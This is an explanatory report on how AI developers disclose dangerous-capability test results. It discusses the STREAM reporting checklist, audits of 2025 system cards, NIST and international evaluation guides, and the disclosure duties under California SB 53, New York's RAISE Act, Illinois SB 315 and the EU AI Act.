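The invented report gets 1.5 out of 3, but the total is misleading because a missing falsification condition lowers it no more than a missing question count does, even though the condition matters much more to a reader who doubts the verdict. McCaslin and colleagues suggest showing the grades in a chart so that readers can see where the gaps are. They consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion. They included the half mark because an incomplete report can still give outsiders some useful information.

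### What STREAM leaves out

STREAM grades the quality of the report, not of the testing. For example, if another AI model graded the answers, one criterion is whether the developer checked that model's grading against people or another automated grader. A developer that didn't check can still get full credit by briefly explaining why. A report on a badly designed test could therefore score very well. This is deliberate, because such a report would give readers enough information to see that the test was bad. But a high grade is not evidence that a model is safe, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using STREAM that way.

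A grader also ignores anything the developer published in another document. For example, a model report gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the benchmark's original paper. This rule saves readers from searching for the evidence, but it penalises a company like Anthropic, which puts some of its reasoning in separate risk reports. A developer with a low grade may therefore have published the missing information elsewhere.

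The first version of STREAM covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues think extending it to cybersecurity and AI self-improvement would be relatively straightforward. Human uplift studies are a more serious omission, because a developer may give such a study more weight than any benchmark. The researchers interviewed people who had run these studies and learned of several problems. Members of the group without AI may use a chatbot at home. Participants who share laboratory equipment can contaminate each other's samples. A company that recruits its own staff may get participants who are more skilled than the attackers it is worried about.

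Each of these problems would distort the measured benefit of the model. If half the comparison group secretly used AI, the difference between the groups would shrink and the model would look less dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers report how they recruited participants, what training in AI use they gave them, whether the model's safeguards were on, and how they tried to prevent rule-breaking. This advice is preliminary and comes with no grading criteria. Until someone adds them, a company could get full marks for reporting its benchmarks while saying almost nothing about the study its conclusion depends on.

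### Three reports from 2025

Reed and colleagues used STREAM to grade OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out between April and June 2025. STREAM has 28 criteria, but their results count 23 because some criteria are alternatives. Three apply when people grade the answers, and three others apply when a model does. Another three apply to a test with a human baseline, and two apply to a test without one. Counting each set of alternatives once removes five criteria.

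At least one report satisfied 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly for at least one test, including eight fully. No report met the other seven. The figure of 16 combines the best parts of all three reports, so the record for any one test was usually much worse:

| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Written questions on laboratory procedure | 11 of 20 | 55% |
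| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Biology research questions (its best result) | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology, and a public set of weapons-related questions (its joint best) | 5 of 19 | 26% |

The number of applicable criteria varies by evaluation. For instance, a multiple-choice test needs no explanation of how graders settled disagreements. The two rows for o3 are examples and may not be its best and worst results.

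These figures suggest that companies could improve their reports with little effort by copying each other's practices, for example by giving both confidence intervals and expert scores for the virology test. Reed and colleagues add that a developer could fill some gaps just by summarising a benchmark's original paper, which normally gives the number of questions and any human scores.

No report gave a sample question, full details of elicitation, or a concrete falsification condition, and these omissions are harder to explain as oversights. Anthropic, for example, tested Claude Opus 4 on 33 private questions about biological weapons and said they covered specific steps in making one. Readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure, or how detailed its answers had to be. They could have learned most of this from a single question with the pathogen's name blacked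 out. Anthropic may have worried about helping attackers or spoiling the test, but one redacted question carries little risk of either.

The audit covers only three reports from one spring, so it can't represent the industry. Reed and colleagues chose them partly because they were unusually detailed. Other companies published too little to compare, or nothing, so the results probably make the industry's reporting look better than it is. But the companies wrote these reports before STREAM existed and couldn't have been trying to follow it. The audit therefore measures what they thought worth publishing in 2025, and it can't show whether STREAM has changed anything.

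The graders also had a stake in the standard, because all three had helped write it. Besides consulting the companies, they had two graders assess most of the tests separately before all three discussed the results. Only one person made the initial assessment of Gemini, though all three reviewed it. These steps reduce the risk that the graders overlooked something in a report, but not the risk that STREAM has the wrong criteria. Someone who thinks forecasts of a model's future performance are unnecessary, for instance, would object to a company losing marks for omitting them.

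Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. OpenAI's 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra supports this, since it gives question counts and explains its indicative thresholds for biology. But Anthropic still didn't say in its 2026 report on Mythos 5.2 what higher score would have changed its verdict on CB-2, so at least one gap from 2025 has persisted through several generations of models. These are only two examples. Grading the same companies' reports every year would show much more reliably whether the reports are improving, and would cost little compared with the testing.

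### The official guides

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released its draft of AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The international network's guide still linked to the draft in July. The draft's three parts give voluntary practices for choosing automated benchmarks on any subject, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. In its request for comments, NIST asked which of the practices were already established and which were only emerging.

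According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft advises evaluators to quantify uncertainty, share details and data, and qualify their claims. It suggests they "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results", and it lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. This goes further than STREAM, which calls for a sample question and summary statistics but not the outcome of every question.

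But a developer can *consider* publishing results for each question, decide against it, and still have followed the advice. An outsider couldn't tell from the report alone whether the developer had followed this practice. Flexible wording makes sense in a guide for everyone from a small business choosing a chatbot to a company testing models for biological weapons risks, but it makes the guide much less useful for holding a particular developer to account.

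The Princeton researchers mainly criticize the draft for concentrating on accuracy and giving too little attention to reliability. They tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and repeated each task five times. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability improved only slightly. Average accuracy doesn't show whether an agent always fails the same tasks or fails different ones on each run. The draft treats repeated runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and certainty, but the researchers want them to be a basic requirement.

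Their argument is about ordinary products, but it applies to dangerous capabilities too. Suppose an attack has ten steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others. It would complete all ten in about 35% of attempts. A model that always got nine of the steps right and always failed the tenth would never complete the attack alone, but an attacker using it with expert help on that step would succeed every time. Both models average 90% per step, so a report that gave only the average would not show this difference.

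Two other NIST projects are even further from a common standard for model reports. The *Extended Outline* (2025) concerns a proposed standard for documenting AI models and datasets. In September 2025 NIST was still asking which items should be required, recommended or informative, and how to include testing. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from August, helps organisations design assessments to suit their own goals. Such assessments may be more useful to the organisations that run them, but they are harder to compare.

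The international network wrote its guide for outside evaluators, particularly new ones. The guide's most detailed advice is about elicitation. It advises evaluators to record every change they make to the prompts or settings, with the reason and the effect, and to keep the questions used for tuning separate from those used for the final score. As a starting point, it suggests a handful of questions for exploration, 70–80% of the test for tuning and 20–30% for the final measurement.

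In the running example, this split could leave 25 of the 100 questions for the final score. If the model got 21 of them right (84%), the 95% interval would run from about 65% to 94%, compared with 74% to 89% for 83 out of 100. The smaller set protects against prompts that happen to suit particular questions, but it makes the score much less precise. The guide says its percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions matters more. The split matters less when a developer wants to rule out a capability, because a low score is still reassuring after over-tuning, as it is after contamination. Either way, readers need to know how many questions the final score is based on.

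The guide has two larger gaps as a reporting standard. It recommends that evaluators keep complete logs, including the model's inputs and outputs, but does not recommend publishing them. It also puts the interpretation of results out of scope, along with human uplift studies, expert assessments and attempts to break safeguards. An evaluator could follow every step and report a carefully measured 83% without saying whether this is alarming, so the guide does not address the problem that critics of the 2025 reports complained about most. The network may have left interpretation out because evaluators disagree about it, or because ten governments would struggle to agree on what counts as dangerous.

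### Forms and automatic records

The two card projects mainly cover ordinary benchmarks, but they show what shorter or automated reporting could achieve. Dhar and colleagues reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting and grouped the problems into three kinds: reports omit details needed to repeat a test, they are hard to find and understand, and they give outsiders too little evidence to assess risks or challenge claims. Their proposed form lists each benchmark's score, metric and prompting type, and has separate spaces for safety tests and outside risk assessments.

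A form makes missing information easier to notice than a long technical report does. On the sample card for a small version of Alibaba's Qwen3, the researchers could fill in 11 capability tests but had to write "N.A." under safety and outside assessment. However, the form has little room to explain results. A developer could enter "83%" under safety without saying what kind of attack the test represents or which score would have been worrying.

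Dhar and colleagues also propose a procedure for challenging a report, which STREAM lacks. The developer would name a team to respond, publish its criteria and deadlines, and correct the report or run more tests if a criticism was right. Anthropic did something similar when it revised its sabotage report in response to METR's questions, but METR had been invited to review it, whereas a member of the public who finds a mistake often has no obvious person to tell.

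Reuel and colleagues argue that manual checklists are a burden, duplicate work that teams have already done for model reports, and have not been widely adopted. Their software instead collects published results from leaderboards, evaluation tools and contributors. It flags missing settings, incomplete documentation, results that only one party has reported, and scores that may not be comparable, but it does not give grades or set a pass mark.

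They applied it to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The smallest unit they examined was one model's result on one benchmark by one metric, and 96.5% of these lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test. The limit on answer length was missing for 95.6%, and the temperature, which controls how much answers vary, was missing for 93.9%. For agent tasks, the evaluation plan and limits were missing in every case.

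In 180 cases where developers and outsiders had both reported a result for the same model and benchmark, outsiders had given 16.6% of the basic settings on average and developers had given none. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, so independent checks were rare. Reuel and colleagues examined 181 groups of results from more than one organisation and found differences above their 5% threshold in 94.

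That last finding is less alarming than it sounds, because the threshold doesn't account for chance. On a test of 100 questions, two honest evaluators could easily get scores more than five points apart. The rate also depends on how the researchers counted. Of all pairs reported by more than one party, only 7.2% differed between parties by more than the threshold.

The most striking figure is that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the 28 fields in the researchers' scheme filled. It needs even more caution, because only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching record in the database that supplies much of the background information. The median benchmark therefore had no record, and the fields that depend on one were presumably empty. Two of the fields, including a link to a plan registered in advance, were empty for every benchmark. Developers may also have stated some of the missing settings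 in PDFs that never reached the database. The figures are good evidence that readers can't find this information in one place, but weaker evidence that nobody published it.

Automatic collection seems best suited to facts a developer has already recorded, such as settings, question counts and scores. It would save safety teams time and make it easier to notice when two organisations' results differ. But software can't collect a falsification condition unless someone has written one. Reuel and colleagues deliberately left most decisions made before or during a test to other systems, such as registers of research plans. A developer would also still have to write the argument for its verdict, so automation could shorten a checklist like STREAM but couldn't replace it.

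### Do checklists improve reports?

A common objection to fixed formats is that they encourage box-ticking. A safety team with a deadline may write something under every heading without considering whether the report answers the important questions. Companies could also treat a high grade as the goal and work on easy items instead of a more convincing test.

McCaslin and colleagues made preventing superficial compliance their first design goal. They removed items whose value to readers was unclear and replaced vague questions with concrete ones. A developer could answer "Does it describe how the test was developed?" with a sentence containing almost no information. It is harder to evade questions about what experience the question-writers had or whether anyone independent reviewed the answer key. If nobody did, the developer has to say so or lose the mark.

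This works well against empty reporting but only partly against box-ticking. Some of STREAM's criteria include requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, such as disclosing problems that arose while people were taking the test. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders will often be unable to tell when a developer has ignored one of these. Concrete questions also can't ensure that a company's reasoning is sound. A developer would get credit for naming a falsification condition that no model was likely to meet, although readers could at least see that the condition was too lenient.

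Medicine has much more experience with this problem. In a Cochrane review published in 2012, Lucy Turner and colleagues combined 50 evaluations of the CONSORT checklist, covering 16,604 trials. Reports in journals that endorsed the checklist were more complete than reports in other journals on 25 of 27 measures, but the difference was statistically significant on only five. Reporting was still incomplete in the endorsing journals.

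The results weakly favour checklists. Journals that endorse CONSORT may already have had better editors and authors, and the reviewers had doubts about the quality of many of the evaluations. Endorsement was also a weak measure, because some journals recommended the checklist without making sure that authors followed it. The review found no sign that CONSORT made reports less complete, which counts somewhat against the fear of box-ticking. But researchers who were only ticking boxes would also write more complete reports, so the review can't show whether researchers also reasoned more carefully.

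A reporting checklist would probably help AI developers more than medical researchers, because developers' reports vary more and have fewer established conventions. But publishing a checklist may have less effect on developers, because they publish their own model reports and can leave out whatever they like. A medical journal's editor can send a paper back if it omits the number of patients or the method of assigning them. McCaslin and colleagues describe a checklist at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, as perhaps the most successful in their field, and there too authors needed someone else's approval to publish. For model reports, the pressure to complete a checklist would have to come from customers, outside evaluators or the law.

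## What the law requires companies to publish

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires large AI developers to publish something about their tests for catastrophic risk. All three laws largely let the company decide how much detail to give. The European Union's rules call for much more detail, but most of it goes to regulators rather than the public.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, came first. New York lawmakers rewrote their state's RAISE Act through the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) to bring it closer to California's law. Illinois has SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The EU's AI Act is binding, and companies can meet its duties on the most advanced models by following the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part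 of a voluntary code of practice.

| Law | Models and companies it covers | Start | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Models whose training took more than 10^26 operations; risk summaries only from companies with over $500 million in annual revenue | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
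| Illinois SB 315 | The same | January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. New York delayed enforcement of its RAISE Act until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

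### What counts as a summary in California

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a "transparency report" by the time it makes a new or substantially modified model available to others. Every covered developer must include basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. Those with more than $500 million in revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their safety framework. A company can put all this in its system card.

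"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

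The Act doesn't define a summary. Suppose the developer in the running example decided that its new model was below its biological threshold and published this:

> We assessed the model for biological risk under our safety framework, using automated tests and expert review. The results did not reach our threshold for stronger safeguards. One outside organisation tested the model. Our safety committee reviewed the findings before release.

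This arguably covers all four items, though it omits the score of 83, the human baseline, the cut-off of 60 and the reason a score above the cut-off didn't matter. A developer that published all of those would satisfy the same duty. Because the Act lists the assessments and their results separately, a court might decide that a bare verdict doesn't summarise the results. The developer could then add "The model answered 83% of the questions correctly," but readers still wouldn't know the human baseline, the cut-off or why the score didn't matter. The Act encourages companies to match or exceed industry best practice in these reports but doesn't require it.

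Some of the missing reasoning could appear in the safety framework, which the largest developers must also publish. The framework must describe how the company defines its thresholds and reviews its assessments before a release. If the company makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer that had written its cut-off of 60 into the framework would therefore have to publicly justify raising it to 85 after seeing a result of 83. This would produce much the same record as the indicative thresholds Reed and colleagues propose.

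But the Act doesn't require any numbers in the framework, and a company has a reason to leave them out because it can be fined for failing to follow its own framework. A promise to "consider the evidence as a whole" is much harder to break than a promise to add safeguards above a score of 60.

### False statements and missing ones

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. In the example, the developer would violate this prohibition if it knew that virologists averaged 40 on the test and still wrote that its model had "no notable ability in virology". The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so sincere belief alone doesn't excuse a careless claim.

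The rule should work better against lies than against weak arguments. A developer that honestly reads too much into an easy test may have a defence, since experts disagree about how to interpret such tests. Leaving out the human baseline is also harder to challenge than inventing one. The rule may discourage detail, because it applies to whatever a company chooses to say about catastrophic risk. A cautious lawyer might advise publishing only the short summary, since the state could call any further sentence misleading.

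Developers may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. New York and Illinois have the same rule. The rule is sensible, but it applies only to text that a company has written and then removed, so a developer that never mentions its elicitation methods in the summary does not have to explain why.

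Some information goes only to the state. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. They partly fill the gap left by reports that are due only when a model is released, but officials still get only a summary, not the underlying tests.

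Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can sue for a penalty, and the penalty provision covers only large developers. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, said in February 2026 that it was too early to judge its effects, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

### New York's rewrite

New York nearly adopted stricter rules. The version of the RAISE Act that Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes required an annual independent audit with a public report and gave state officials access to unredacted safety protocols. The governor signed the Act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier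 AI Models* (2026). The final law has no audit requirement and lower fines than the original proposal, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes.

New York's remaining provisions on evaluations are almost identical to California's, including the word "summaries". One difference is that New York requires a company's framework to describe "in detail" how it handles its thresholds and the other required topics, while California requires only that the framework "describes" this. The phrase "in detail" gives New York stronger grounds to object to a vague framework, though it doesn't apply to the report on each model.

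New York may also be able to add detail later. According to the law firm Davis Polk, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the Act. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the office can make rules. If that power extends to transparency reports, the office could specify what a summary must contain without a new statute. The office must also agree to any schedule other than quarterly for the confidential summaries on internal use, while a California developer can set its own schedule.

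### Audits in Illinois

Illinois copied the requirement for these four summaries and added that they must be machine-readable, "to facilitate verification of model claims". The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that neither California nor New York requires this. The format would help projects that collect results automatically, such as Evaluation Cards. But a machine-readable summary could still report a result as "below threshold" instead of "83%", so the format doesn't guarantee that companies will publish numbers.

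The larger addition is an annual independent audit from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls Illinois the first state to require one for frontier models, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as part of a shift from self-reporting to verification. The company must give the auditor access to unredacted versions of everything it published under the Act, but may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. The state also receives the redacted copy.

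The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the Act, which includes following its own framework, not whether the model is safe. If the developer in the example had promised a human baseline for every biological test, an auditor could report that it never tested any virologists. If it had promised only "appropriate testing", the auditor might have to accept the 83 on its own. Audits therefore make a specific framework more valuable to the public, but they also give companies another reason to write a vague one.

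Another weakness is that an annual audit will often cover models that customers have already stopped using. It could still uncover a developer's bad practices before they affect the next model.

The company chooses and pays the auditor but can't make payment depend on the findings, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. These rules address the most obvious conflicts of interest, but it's unclear from the text whether a joint business like the one between Anthropic and Accenture counts as a financial interest.

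Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, included third-party audits, but the governor vetoed it and SB 53 left them out. Wiener thinks they could return under the next governor. Two other California bills deal more with who may vouch for a developer than with which test results the developer publishes. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with the state.

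Six companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee in the White House accord of September 2026. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes the meeting with President Trump as an endorsement of self-regulation over government oversight. The accord has no legal force, so it gives nobody a right to see a company's scores or reasoning.

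### Europe's two versions

A company that signs the EU code must give a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. On evaluations, the report must include:

- all results relevant to systemic risk, with an explanation of how the company ran and scored each test, how it elicited the model's abilities, and how people scored where there is a human baseline;
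- at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the Office asks;
- a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and with the model fully elicited;
- a detailed justification for accepting the risk, and the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold;
- an account of how the company decided to go ahead, including any influence from outside evaluators.

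This covers all four layers. The fourth item comes close to a falsification condition, but it concerns future events. A company could satisfy it by writing that its argument would fail if someone found a way round its filters, without saying which test score would have stopped the release.

The random samples are a useful check because the company can't pick its best examples, but five is a small number. Suppose 10 of the 100 questions in the running example have wrong answers in the key. A random sample of five would include at least one faulty question about 42% of the time, and a sample of 20 would include one about 90% of the time. Someone at the Office would also need to know enough virology to notice the mistake.

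The code also sets requirements for the tests themselves, which STREAM deliberately avoids doing. Evaluations must be reproducible and support conclusions about how the model would behave outside the test. Testers must match the elicitation skills of the attackers the company is worried about. The code treats 20 business days as a suitable testing period for most risks. Companies must use qualified outside evaluators unless they searched properly and found none, or the model is at least as safe as an earlier one that passed a full assessment.

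Companies must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on sale, removing only what national security laws require. If the Office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it supplies its justification for release straight away. This is close to the compromise of a short document on launch day and a fuller one later, except that both go to officials.

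The public is entitled to much less than officials are. A company must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary must include high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, but the company can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its protections. In the example, officials would see the 83, the virologists' scores and the developer's reasons for discounting them, while the public might read a paragraph much like the one that seems to satisfy California's law.

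A company doesn't have to publish even a summary if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. The reference model must have passed a full assessment or gone on sale before the code came out. This requirement should limit the gradual increase in risk that comes from comparing each model only with the last, but outsiders may have no summary with which to check the comparison.

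Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models. It can demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also fine a company that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer. These powers also apply to companies that never signed the code, because the duties come from the Act.

How much protection this gives depends on the officials who read the reports. The experts who led the chapter's drafting urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and to pay enough to attract leading specialists. They had assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. Confidential reports also don't amount to attestation, because the code doesn't bind the AI Office. Officials could read a Model Report, find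 the argument weak and never tell the public.

| Instrument | Result | Method | Interpretation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Summary | Summary of the assessments and of outside involvement | General approach to thresholds, in the framework | Summary of steps under the framework |
| New York RAISE Act | Summary | As in California | Approach to thresholds "in detail", in the framework | As in California |
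| Illinois SB 315 | Machine-readable summary | As in California | As in California, from 2028 | As in California, plus a redacted audit of compliance |
| EU code, public version | High-level description, where necessary | No specific duty | No specific duty | High-level description of safeguards |
| EU code, AI Office only | All relevant results | Full description | Detailed justification | How the company decided |
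| White House accord | No legal duty | No legal duty | No legal duty | No legal duty |

### How specific should the law be?

SB 53 itself contains the best evidence for a more specific law. In it, the California Legislature found that some developers' reporting was not consistent or sufficient, and concluded that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary. The law makes summaries mandatory, but two companies can comply with reports that have almost nothing in common.

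A list of required facts would also be easier to enforce, because anyone can check whether a report gives the number of questions, but lawyers could dispute whether a paragraph is an adequate summary. If every large developer had to publish the same facts, none would lose out to rivals by publishing them. Anthropic has accepted part of this argument. It supported SB 53 but wanted later rules to require more detail about safety tests, according to La Nación's *Respaldada por Anthropic*.

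La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that Anthropic also liked the law's reliance on disclosure rather than technical requirements. Lawmakers have good reasons to be careful about prescribing tests. Tests go out of date quickly, and a statute that named OpenAI's protein-binding test would have obliged the company to keep running it after finding that the software gave away the answer. No reporting standard is generally accepted yet, and a fixed list in a statute could encourage box-ticking.

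These objections are strong against a law that prescribes particular tests or pass marks, but much weaker against one that prescribes which facts a company must give about the tests it chose. Facts such as the number of attempts, the human baseline and the result that would have changed the company's conclusion will matter as much for next year's tests as for this year's. The EU code shows that such a list is possible, since it covers methods, scoring, elicitation and justification without naming any benchmark. Its list is for confidential reports, so a public version would need exceptions for dangerous details and trade secrets, which the American laws already contain.

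Lawmakers could leave the details to an agency or an outside standard. The state laws already require each framework to describe how the company incorporates national and international standards. If NIST finalises its guide to benchmark evaluations, for example, companies would have to explain their approach to it, though they could say they follow very little of it.

### State or federal rules

Some opponents of the state laws object more to the prospect of fifty states regulating the same models than to what the laws contain. A developer that releases one model nationwide would gain little from writing fifty different reports about it. Anthropic said it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but added that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington agreed on them. President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 discouraged state regulation in favour of a uniform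 national policy.

An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and states kept enacting AI laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026. Wiener called it "absurd" for the federal government to do nothing about AI while telling states to do the same. He thinks SB 53 would make a good national standard.

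For evaluation reports, the objection that state laws create a patchwork is weak so far. The three laws use nearly the same words, so one system card could satisfy all of them if the company also supplied its summaries in a machine-readable format. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the states have effectively created a national standard. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed this approach, which it calls "reverse federalism". The laws differ more on other subjects, such as the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident, which is 15 days in California but 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

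Copying California's wording also has drawbacks. Each state that does so leaves "summaries" undefined. If a state later asked for human baselines or falsification conditions, critics would accuse it of breaking up the common standard.

Congress could replace the state rules, and by its own terms SB 53 does not apply where it conflicts with federal law. A developer can already satisfy some state duties by following a federal standard the state has approved. In California and New York, this applies only to incident reporting. In Illinois, it can cover the whole Act, but only if the federal standard also requires independent audits.
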